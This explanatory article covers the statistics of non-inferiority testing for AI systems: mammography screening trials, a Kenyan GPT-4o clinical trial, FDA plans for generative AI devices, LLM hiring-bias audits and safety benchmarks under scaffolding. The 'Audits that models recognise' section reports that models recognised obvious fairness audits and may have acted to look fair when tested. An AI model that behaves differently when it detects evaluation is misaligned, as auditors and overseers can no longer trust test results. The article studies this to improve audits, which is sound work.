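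Finding more cancers doesn't prove the method is safe, because screening also finds some that would never have caused illness. The main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, set a margin of 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' rates had to be below 1.20.

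There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI method passed, though only just. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 and 52,872, which means about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The standard formula for the upper limit reproduces the published figure:

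$$0.88 \times e^{1.96\sqrt{1/82 + 1/93}} \approx 1.18$$

By the same formula, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the limit to 1.21, and the method would have failed. If AI had no effect on interval cancers, a trial with this many interval cancers would pass only about a quarter of the time. The investigators needed more than 100,000 women and a result in AI's favour to rule out a 20% increase, or about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

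ecancer, a cancer news site, reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The trial doesn't establish that. Its interval includes a ratio of 1, and the P value for a difference was 0.41. What it does provide is good evidence against an increase of more than 18%. Better evidence of a benefit comes from sensitivity, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The investigators did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the additional cancers were harmless.

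### Five percentage points in the NHS

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared the decisions of a Google program with those of the first human reader on mammograms of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services. A cancer found up to 39 months after screening counted as missed if it had not been flagged, so sensitivity was low for both, at 54.1% for the program and 43.7% for the reader. Specificity was 94.3% for the program and 95.2% for the reader.

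The margin was five percentage points for each measure. The program was clearly better on sensitivity and 0.9 points worse on specificity, so it passed both tests.

The same five-point margin allows very different losses in specificity and sensitivity. The first reader raised a false alarm for 4.8% of women without cancer. A program could raise one for almost 9.8%, twice as many, and stay within the margin. On sensitivity, the margin would allow a program to miss about one in nine of the cancers that the first reader finds. Kelly and colleagues call the margin stringent by the standards of earlier screening studies, but acknowledge that small losses of specificity can greatly increase the number of healthy women who have unnecessary tests.

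From their figures, the program would have flagged about 200 more cancers than the first reader and raised about 1,000 more false alarms, or about five for each additional cancer. Other readers would review many of those alarms before anyone called a woman back. Two separate non-inferiority tests can't determine whether this tradeoff is a good one, which is a clinical question.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a program can fail in a small group of women because there is too little data. In one of ten bands of a deprivation index, the program's sensitivity was seven points higher than the reader's, but it failed because the interval ran from 10 points worse to 24 points better. It also failed for women of mixed ethnicity, of whom only 21 had cancer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a proper test needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group,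 which means 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. An overall pass therefore does not show that the program is non-inferior for every group.

### A shift in live data

The investigators then ran the program at 12 London screening sites from November 2023 to February 2024, without letting its results affect anyone's care. The program scored each mammogram, and a score above a threshold counted as a decision to recall the woman for more tests. The investigators had used older images to choose the threshold for each service, aiming for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. After about two weeks, they saw that the program was marking far too many women for recall, so they raised the threshold.

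| Service | Threshold | Program's recall rate | First reader's recall rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | 11.3% | 3.8% | 7.5 |
| 1 | Adjusted | 6.7% | 4.7% | 2.0 |
| 2 | Initial | 12.3% | 5.3% | 7.0 |
| 2 | Adjusted | 10.0% | 4.7% | 5.3 |

Screening found cancer in fewer than 1% of these women, so the gaps were almost all false alarms. At the initial threshold, the program would have failed the five-point margin for specificity that it had passed easily on the older images. After the adjustment, it met the two-point target at the first service but not at the second.

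The program still ranked mammograms well. A common measure of this is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.98 on both old and new images when the investigators counted only cancers found at screening. But the threshold was in the wrong place. Clinics had bought newer X-ray machines, and in the earlier data the program had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on one newer model, compared with 6.3% on its predecessor. Human readers had also begun to recall fewer healthy women.

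A clinic can easily change the threshold, but checking the effect is slow. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but causes some cancers to be missed. The clinic can count recalls within two weeks, while many missed cancers take up to three years to appear, so it has to judge the new threshold mainly by recalls. Passing the original non-inferiority test doesn't show that the new threshold is acceptable, because that result applied to one combination of program, threshold, machines and women.

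### Two versions of one product

In London only the program's surroundings changed, but software companies also change the program itself. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of a product called Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018. Femtech Insider identifies Transpara as the program used in MASAI. The newer version, 2.1, reached clinics in December 2024, two years after MASAI enrolled its last participants, so the trial's result applies to an older version.

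Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means high risk. Version 2.1 performed better overall than version 1.7, with an AUC of 0.928 compared with 0.908, counting both cancers found at screening and those that appeared within two years. But it also gave a score of 10 to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled (963 compared with 774).

| Score in the two versions | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers |
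|---|---|---|
| 10 in both | 631 | 66 |
| Rose to 10 in version 2.1 | 58 | 23 |
| Fell below 10 in version 2.1 | 11 | 24 |
| Below 10 in both | 37 | 87 |
| Total | 737 | 200 |

The interval cancers are the most interesting group, because radiologists had missed them and a program might have caught them. Version 1.7 gave 90 of the 200 a score of 10 and version 2.1 gave 89, but 47 of the women got a 10 from only one version. For 24 of them it was the older version, so the newer one would have given no warning.

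The near-identical totals also don't prove non-inferiority. The update lost one case in 200, or half a percentage point. Because so many individual results changed, the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about −6 to 7 points. With a margin of five points, version 2.1 would fail on interval cancers, even though it is probably the better product. To reach a firm answer, a company would need several hundred interval cancers, which occur in only about two of every 1,000 women screened.

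### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that makes a significant change to a medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. This works better for a pacemaker than for software that improves several times a year. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

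For a mammography program, a plan might allow the manufacturer to adjust the threshold at each clinic as long as the recall rate stays within two percentage points of the human rate, and to release a new version if it is non-inferior to the old one on a fixed set of images. The regulator no longer has to assume that the system never changes, only that it changes in ways the regulator has already considered. Kelly and colleagues list such plans among the rules that breast-screening AI will need.

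The choice of comparator affects how far performance can fall over successive updates. If a plan allowed each version to lose two points of sensitivity compared with the previous one, five updates could lower sensitivity by ten points. Drug regulators worry about the same problem, which is called reference drift. The manufacturer can avoid it by comparing every version with the one the FDA first authorised, or with human readers. It should also test on new images from time to time. Otherwise it may choose updates that happen to do well on the old images, and its tests won't show how they perform on images from clinics' new machines.

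A plan works only for changes that someone can describe beforehand. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that this is a problem for products built on language models, because a new underlying model, a reworded instruction or a different set of reference documents can change how the product behaves. Often another company makes the model and decides when to update it.

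### "No significant difference" in Kenya

Even before anyone updates them, language models are harder to test than mammography programs, which are used to answer one question about one kind of image. A doctor can consult a language model about any complaint, so no single outcome measures its performance on all of them.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, read the officers' notes during each consultation and gave advice with a green, yellow or red signal. The investigators randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without it and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failure included returning with unresolved symptoms,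 unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis, or death.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which was not statistically significant. Because treatment failure was rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of risks.

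It would be easy to conclude that the model is at least as safe as ordinary care. To test that claim, the investigators would have needed a margin, and they had not set one. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Here is what happens if their results are held to the 20% margin from MASAI:

| Outcome | Ratio, with AI to without | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Upper limit below 1.20? |
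|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, adjusted | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 | No | Yes |
| Treatment failure, unadjusted | 1.08 | 0.82 to 1.42 | No | No |
| Death or hospital admission, adjusted | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 | No | No |

None of the three results is significant, but only one would pass a non-inferiority test. The last row matters most for safety. There were 14 deaths or admissions with the model and 17 without, but the data are also compatible with the model almost doubling the odds of such events. Agweyu and colleagues write in their abstract that the assistance "was safe", but their later warning that the absence of a difference is not evidence of equal safety is the better guide. According to simulations they cite, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events.

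The unadjusted ratio in the second row is calculated directly from the patient counts and treats patients as independent, although each officer saw about 90 of them. Correcting for this with the allowance the investigators used when planning the trial raises the ratio's upper limit from 1.42 to about 1.5.

The first two rows give opposite results, probably for the same reason that pooled hiring figures can mislead. At one clinic, officers with the model saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics where the AI group was larger, the raw totals would make the model look worse than it was. The adjusted figure, which was also the main analysis, is more believable because the estimate favoured the model at 14 of the 16 clinics.

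Even so, a margin chosen after the results are known proves little, because anyone can pick one that the data satisfy. A 20% increase would mean about four more treatment failures per 1,000 patients. Nobody had decided beforehand whether that was acceptable for a tool that costs about four US cents per patient and improves clinical notes. (Reviewers judged that officers with the model more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.)

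How officers used the model also affects what a pass would mean. Expert reviewers examined 1,000 cases in which the model gave a red alert and judged its advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers fully followed the advice in only 195 of these cases. They also shared clinics and could exchange ideas, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to the model. Agweyu and colleagues note that such mixing would make the groups look more alike. Greater similarity makes a non-inferiority trial easier to pass, so a harmful tool could pass if most officers ignored it.

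### A verdict that depended on four categories

A study of brain haemorrhage did set a margin in advance, but the result still depended on a detail of the method. When a burst artery causes bleeding around the brain, some patients lose blood supply to part of the brain several days later. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) compared how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Thinking and two intensive care specialists predicted which patients this would happen to. The model and the specialists used the same records from a Turkish hospital, first from day 1 only, then adding day 3, then day 5.

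The non-inferiority margin was 0.10 AUC. The model scored between 0.703 and 0.747, and the specialists scored between 0.712 and 0.764. The model passed the non-inferiority test against both specialists at all three stages.

However, the model had given its predictions as percentages from 0 to 100, while the specialists had chosen one of four bands: 0–25%, 26–50%, 51–75% and 76–100%. Suppose the model gives a 45% risk to a patient who later develops the complication and 30% to one who doesn't. It gets full credit for ranking the pair correctly. A specialist who made the same estimates would put both patients in the second band, and a tie earns only half credit.

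When the investigators sorted the model's answers into the same four bands, its day-1 AUC fell from 0.703 to 0.666. This was an estimated 0.058 lower than the first specialist's AUC (95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.109 to −0.012) and 0.046 lower than the second's (−0.105 to 0.010). The model failed at day 1 because both intervals extend below the −0.10 margin. It was also significantly worse than the first specialist, since that interval is entirely below zero. It still passed at the later stages, though the lower limits at day 3 were −0.098.

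Neither version of the comparison is obviously right. A doctor using the model would see its percentages, so discarding them understates what the product offers. But the original analysis partly rewarded the model for using a finer scale. The investigators could have avoided the problem by asking the specialists for percentages too.

The margin is generous. Specialists with AUCs of 0.712 and 0.764 are 0.212 and 0.264 better than chance, so a loss of 0.10 is between 38% and 47% of the specialists' advantage over guessing. Drug investigators often allow a loss of half the comparator's effect, but they start from a cautious estimate of that effect, which would have made the margin smaller here. Ay and colleagues justify 0.10 partly by its earlier use in a study of software that scores stroke scans. They add that the model was meant to help specialists, not replace them, and that other uses may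 call for a stricter margin.

A simple brain-swelling score that anyone can calculate from the admission scan had an AUC of 0.716, slightly above the model's 0.703 on day 1. The model was non-inferior to two experienced doctors, but doctors do about as well as that score on this task, so a comparison with specialists alone doesn't show whether the model improves on the score.

The investigators used the public ChatGPT website, which showed the model's name but no fixed version number, so another hospital might not be able to repeat the test on the same product. About a quarter of the model's high-confidence predictions were wrong, so a doctor could not have used its stated confidence to judge when to trust it.

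### Why the FDA doubts its usual tests

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on products that generate text, images or other content. The paper is not guidance, and the agency left open whether its ideas would need new legislation.

Hall Render summarises why the FDA doubts that its usual software tests are enough for generative AI. Older medical software takes a limited range of inputs and gives predictable outputs. A generative product accepts almost any question, may carry out several tasks in one conversation, can answer similar questions differently, and can change after release. An earlier FDA document raised similar doubts, and Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, cites it in advising that existing quantitative methods may be insufficient for generative AI.

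The FDA would therefore look first at what a product does and how serious a mistake would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some examples from the FDA's paper. Suggesting a cream for a poison ivy rash is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high-risk, even though the product only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice less directive. Sending everyone to hospital would also count as a failure.

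### Testing a product like a doctor

The FDA is considering using a competency assessment, modelled on medical licensing, as evidence. Licensing examiners test a doctor on a range of skills and then watch her practise, rather than testing her on every patient she might meet. A manufacturer would first test its finished product, not just the underlying language model, on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases. The benchmarks would cover ten areas, including recognising emergencies, staying within the approved purpose when a user pushes for more, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and coping with different dialects. The manufacturer would set its acceptance criteria in advance.

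It would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. Innolitics lists five methods, from least to most rigorous: tests on past patients' data, silent use alongside normal care, consultations with actors, clinicians' review of real cases, and a prospective study of patients. The London mammography test, an example of silent use, revealed a problem that tests on 115,973 old examinations had not.

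There is also evidence that benchmark scores can lead regulators to overestimate how much a model will help doctors. In a trial Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%.

When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the product with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". This is again a non-inferiority test, but without a margin, and it still needs a stable comparator. Doctors' performance may change as they come to rely on AI. In one study that Sánchez cites, doctors doing colonoscopies without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before AI became routine at their clinics and in 22.4% afterwards. The six-point drop is larger than the five-point margin in the NHS study, though this was a before-and-after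 comparison, so something other than AI may explain it. A new program that found adenomas in 18% of patients would be within five points of the doctors' later rate but more than ten points below their earlier one.

### Less certainty before approval

The most important question in the discussion paper is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely after approval. The manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or watch for gradual changes in performance. The results from before approval would be the baseline.

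Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring such products to market, strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a pre-approval study measures one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and that monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. The London study supports this argument. Innolitics also suggests that manufacturers rerun their tests every night, in case a supplier has changed the underlying model without notice.

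But monitoring has sample-size problems too. Suppose clinicians review 100 conversations a month and a product's rate of serious errors doubles from 1% to 2%. They would need roughly 900 conversations, or nine months of reviews, to have about an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the product handles 10,000 conversations a month, patients would have received about 900 additional seriously wrong answers by then. Nightly benchmarks are faster, but they find only problems that the test cases cover. The exchange therefore makes most sense for products whose mistakes are frequent enough for reviewers to detect an increase quickly and mild enough to be corrected afterwards.

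Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that a manufacturer should derive its acceptance criteria from a specification of what the device must do, but that the FDA does not explain how to write one for a product with such varied outputs. She thinks this question should come before any discussion of test methods. She also notes that the FDA's earlier guidance on other devices allowed for a similar exchange, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make it. Covington adds that the FDA has not said how much evidence each level of risk would require.

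Responsibility for monitoring is also disputed. The FDA asked how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Groups representing healthcare providers want developers to answer for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). That is reasonable for benchmarks, but a developer can't see everything that happens in a clinic. By November the FDA had received more than 500 comments (RAPS, *GenAI*).

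British regulators are working on the same problems through practical trials. In 2024 the UK's medicines and devices agency, the MHRA, set up the AI Airlock, a programme to work with manufacturers on products that existing rules don't fit well. The pilot included software that drafts part of a radiologist's report and a service that monitors AI tools after hospitals install them.

The FDA may take years to turn its questions into rules. It published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later, and in the meantime it decided applications individually. Covington expects that policy on generative products could develop just as slowly. Innolitics gives the example of UpDoc, a generative product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc converses with patients through a language model but follows a fixed medical protocol under a clinician's supervision.

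## 2024 to 2026: the tests tried on language models

A medical product has an intended use, so investigators know roughly what to test. Researchers testing a general-purpose language model must choose the task, the questions and the surrounding software themselves. Several recent experiments measure how much those choices affect the result.

### Twenty-four invented applicants

The four-fifths rule assumes a pool of real applicants. A language model has no applicants until an employer uses it, so testers invent them. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) used short profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients, without demographic details. It presented each profile to a model under six kinds of name, which suggested a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The model scored each profile and decided whether to advance the applicant, approve the loan or escalate the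 case.

The researchers tested three of Anthropic's Claude models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using up to five versions of the instructions. One version told the model to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic before deciding. They collected 7,909 decisions and analysed 34 combinations of model, task and instructions.

Only one combination had an adverse impact ratio below 0.80. Given the plainest instructions for choosing job applicants, Claude Sonnet advanced 64.6% of profiles with Black women's names and 50.0% of the same profiles with white men's names, a ratio of 0.774. The model judged each of the 24 profiles twice under each set of names, so these percentages are 31 and 24 approvals out of 48. One more approval for the white men's names would have raised the ratio to 25/31, or 0.81, and the model would have passed.

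Morla and colleagues describe the effect as small and note that their 24 deliberately chosen synthetic profiles are not a population. The rule also ignores sampling error, so a model can easily fail it with a sample this small. They call the ratio a screening statistic, not a finding of adverse impact in a deployed system. Names are also an imperfect signal of race because they suggest social class too. With only five names per group, the study can't separate the effect of a group from the effect of particular names.

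The scores give better evidence of a real difference. In four hiring combinations, including the one that failed the four-fifths rule, the scores differed between groups more consistently than chance would explain, even after a correction for multiple tests. White men's names scored lowest in all four. The other three combinations passed the four-fifths rule, so the rule missed most of the differences that a more sensitive test detected. However, the highest and lowest groups were only 1.4 to 2.7 points apart out of 100, which an employer might reasonably consider too small to matter.

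Comparing the best of six groups with the worst also exaggerates differences. If six numbers vary only by chance, the largest and smallest will usually be further apart than two numbers picked in advance. For normally distributed noise, the average spread is 2.53 standard deviations among six numbers and 1.13 between two, a ratio of 2.25. An earlier draft of *AgentFairBench* compared a six-group spread with the difference between two repeated runs and treated the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity, although nearly all of it came from comparing six numbers with two.

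The four-fifths rule has the same weakness. If six groups of 48 different people apply to a fair employer and everyone has a 57% chance of selection, the lowest group's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the highest group's about 80% of the time. *AgentFairBench* avoids most of this noise by using the same 24 profiles in every group, so differences in their quality cancel out. Auditors can match applicants this way only in experiments, not among an employer's real applicants.

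### Ten thousand real candidates

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared nine general-purpose language models with Match Score, a product of Eightfold, which sells hiring software and employed all the authors. The researchers used about 10,000 pairs of a real candidate and a job from 2023 and 2024, and removed names and other personal details from the résumés. Each model scored how well the candidate suited the job. A candidate counted as selected if the score was at or above that model's median.

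For eight of the nine language models, the racial group with the lowest selection rate had a ratio below 0.80, ranging from 0.640 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.786 for its o4-mini. DeepSeek R1 narrowly passed with 0.809. All nine models passed on sex alone but failed when the researchers divided candidates by race and sex together. Match Score had a ratio of 0.957 for race and 0.906 for the combined groups.

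Eightfold had a commercial interest in this result. Its researchers chose the data, instructions and cutoff, and they compared a product trained on hiring records with models not trained for the task. The accuracy measure may also have favoured Match Score. It was based on which candidates employers had interviewed, offered a job or hired, and Match Score's ratings could have influenced those decisions if the employers had seen them.

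Some of the failures are also uncertain. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.774 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.70 to 0.85, which includes the threshold. Native Americans had its lowest selection rate, 59.3% compared with 76.6% for Asian candidates, while the ratio for Black candidates was 0.86. The study compared seven racial groups and fourteen combined groups, which made it more likely that at least one ratio would be low by chance. Chance probably doesn't explain all the failures, since o3-mini and several other models were well below the threshold.

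Morla and colleagues changed only the name on each application, which isolated the model's response to a demographic cue, but they did not use a real pool of applicants. Anzenberg and colleagues used real candidates who differed in experience and qualifications, so a low ratio could arise even if a model treated equally qualified people alike. An employer would need both kinds of evidence. It would also need to test with its own cutoff, because GPT-4o "selected" about 68% of candidates in the Anzenberg study, far more than most employers would interview.

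### Harmful or harmless answers

The four-fifths rule can give different results depending on whether a safety tester counts harmful or harmless answers, just as it can when an employer counts rejections instead of hires. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to 2% of questions in Swahili and 1% in English, the harm rate is twice as high in Swahili, but the ratio of the harmless-answer rates is 0.99. If the English harm rate stayed at 1%, the Swahili rate would have to exceed 20.8% for that ratio to fall below 0.80.

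If the tester counts harmful answers instead, the rule becomes so strict that harm rates of 1% and 0.79% would fail. The tester would need about 35,000 questions in each language to detect a difference between 1% and 0.8% with 80% power, but only about 2,300 to distinguish 2% from 1%. If testers publish both harm rates, no one can use a ratio of 0.99 to hide a twofold difference. Testers must still decide how large a difference is acceptable, and a threshold designed for job applications is little help with that.

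### Audits that models recognise

An auditor also has to choose the format of the question. In a benchmark on charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalised some minority groups when they ranked requests side by side. If this happens generally, a developer could get the test result it wants by choosing the format.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested the idea with 40,726 requests to five recent models. They took profiles from *AgentFairBench* and had the models rate each application from 1 to 5, accept or reject it, or rank it in a group of four.

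The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the same applications scored 0.047 points higher with Black names than with white names. The models shortlisted 56% of applications, with a racial gap of about 0.2 percentage points, so the adverse impact ratio was above 0.99.

Being first in the list gained a candidate about a tenth of a place. In standardised units this effect was 0.094, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish which was larger. The study's title therefore slightly overstates its evidence. List order may have mattered as much as demographics, which mattered very little. Auditors can control for the order effect by placing each group equally often in each position, as Vohra and Ravikiran did.

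Vohra and Ravikiran checked their audit's assay sensitivity, its ability to detect a real difference, by planting disparities of known size in the medical triage rankings. They measured planted disparities of 0.25 and 0.50 as 0.19 and 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. They also fixed their margins in advance, taking them from the effects in the charity study. After collecting more hiring rankings, they could rule out a penalty for Black applicants as large as their margin of 0.067 places. They couldn't rule it out for lending or triage, where their estimates were less precise.

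They also found a false result in their own audit. When they reworded the instructions, Black names seemed to lower hiring ratings by 0.32 points. But the schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications, which received an average rating of 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. When they compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect was 0.01 points.

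To test whether the models could recognise the audit, Vohra and Ravikiran showed them the earlier requests in a new session and asked what each was for. Some requests contained four applications that were identical except for names suggesting different races. The models described 89% of these requests as fairness or bias tests in their own words, and 100% when they chose from a list of possible purposes. Other requests disguised the audit by including applicants of varying quality. The models described only 2% of these requests as fairness tests in their own words.

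When the models chose from a list of purposes, the share of disguised audits they identified as fairness tests rose to 70%. But they also chose "fairness test" for 74% of similar requests that contained no demographic contrast. The list apparently led the models to that answer, so their answers in their own words are the better measure here.

In the obvious audits, the models gave all four applicants the same rank every time. They may have recognised a test and tried to look fair, but they also tied applicants who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The instructions allowed ties and the applications were otherwise identical, so a tie was a sensible answer anyway. The experiment can't show whether the models tied applicants because they recognised a test or because the applications were so similar.

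Disguising an audit is therefore worthwhile, mainly because it produces rankings that an auditor can analyse. It doesn't show that a model behaves the same way in actual use. A model's later description of a request is weak evidence of what influenced its original answer, and the model might respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

### One model in four configurations

A developer usually tests a bare model, which receives a question and returns an answer. Customers often use the same model inside a scaffold. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured the difference for six leading models, using their February 2026 versions and 60,112 scored answers. Each model answered questions directly and through three scaffolds:

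- ReAct, in which the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools such as a calculator.
- A critic, in which a second copy of the model reviews the answer and the first copy may revise it.
- Map-reduce, in which the model splits the task into smaller questions, answers them separately and combines the results.

Gringras set a margin of two percentage points in advance. A scaffold counted as equivalent to direct use if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change in the safety score lay between −2 and +2. This is stricter than a non-inferiority test, because a large improvement also fails.

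On average across all the benchmarks, ReAct and the critic each lowered the score by 0.8 points and counted as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. The results for individual benchmarks were much less reassuring, with only four of the 12 comparisons showing equivalence:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias (BBQ) | **−0.2** (−0.7 to 0.3) | −7.6 (−8.6 to −6.5) | −8.3 (−9.2 to −7.5) |
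| Resisting agreement with the user (sycophancy) | **0.3** (−1.1 to 1.7) | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | 0.2 (−1.5 to 2.1) |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | **0.6** (−0.1 to 1.3) | 4.1 (3.2 to 5.1) | −19.4 (−20.5 to −18.1) |
| Refusing the right requests (XSTest and OR-Bench) | −5.2 (−6.4 to −4.1) | **−0.5** (−1.2 to 0.3) | 6.7 (5.0 to 8.4) |

*Change in safety score from direct use, in percentage points, with 90% confidence intervals. Bold marks equivalence.*

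Of the eight comparisons that failed, four were clear losses and three were improvements. The eighth, map-reduce on sycophancy, failed by less than a tenth of a point. Under a non-inferiority test with the same two-point margin, eight of the 12 comparisons would have passed. A regulator who asked only whether a scaffold made results worse would therefore get a more favourable answer than one who asked whether the original test result still described the product.

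The critic's near-zero average includes a 7.6-point loss on bias and a 4.1-point gain on misconceptions. Averaging across models can hide larger differences. On sycophancy, map-reduce barely changed the overall score, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8, so a customer using either model would learn almost nothing from the average.

Part of the map-reduce loss came from how the test worked. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. Gringras restored the options on 200 questions about bias and misconceptions, which recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models but none of it for Llama 4. The lower scores therefore don't necessarily mean that the models had become less safe.

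In a separate experiment, switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions changed scores on the safety benchmarks by about 5 to 20 points. The share of answers that resisted agreeing with the user rose from 33.7% to 53.3%, and the best model on this measure changed from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6. Gringras scored the multiple-choice answers with a fixed rule and the open-ended ones with a language model, so these changes reflect both the format and the scoring method.

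Simple programming mistakes can also have large effects on test results. One of Gringras's scoring programs identified the chosen option by looking for a capital letter, and it sometimes mistook the word "I" in sentences such as "I can determine that" for the choice. This contributed to a false 48-point gap between two commercial scaffolds, which fell to 15 points after a correction. Gringras found the error by reading the raw answers; a larger sample would not have removed it.

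The study calls for some caution because Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, although map-reduce still lowered the average by 5.6 points with Opus excluded from the analysis. The benchmarks also measure fairly mild problems, not help with weapons or cyberattacks. In addition, the two-point margin would allow a model's harm rate to double from 2% to 4%.

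The obvious remedy is to test every configuration that people will use. A company with one finished product can manage this, but the developer of the underlying model can't test every scaffold its customers might build. If two configurations both have a true safety rate of 90%, a tester needs about 3,500 separate questions in each to have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of two percentage points. Asking both the same questions reduces the number. A single average score is a poor substitute for testing each configuration. Gringras estimated how reliably such an average would distinguish between models if the benchmarks and scaffolds changed, and got 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88.

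### A hundred templates, a hundred wordings

If a developer tests one configuration with 10,000 questions and gets no harmful answers, the harm rate is below about three in 10,000 by the zero-failure bound. That rate still allows up to 30,000 harmful answers in 100 million uses, and the bound assumes the questions are independent.

If the developer wrote 100 templates and reworded each one 100 times, with a correlation of 0.5 within each template, the effective sample size is

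$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{10{,}000}{1 + 99 \times 0.5} \approx 198$$

The bound rises to 1.5%, or 1.5 million harmful answers in 100 million uses. More rewording hardly helps, but more templates help a great deal:

| Templates | Wordings of each | Total questions | Effective sample | Upper bound on harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 198 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 200 | 1.5% |
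| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,818 | 0.16% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.03% |

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. A test in which every answer is harmless can't show whether failures come in groups, so the developer has to estimate the correlation from another test that produced failures, such as one on an earlier model.

When a test does produce failures, statisticians can account for the grouping without knowing the correlation. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) describes a method for classification programs, intended mainly for medical data, where a group might be several images of one patient. The method adds up the errors within each group and uses the variation between groups to calculate the confidence interval.

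Suppose a model gives 50 harmful answers to the 10,000 questions, a rate of 0.5%. If the developer treats the questions as independent, the 95% interval runs from 0.36% to 0.64%. If the failures all came from five templates, ten from each, the method gives an interval from 0.07% to 0.93%, about three times as wide. A developer with a limit of 0.7% would pass by the first calculation and fail by the second.

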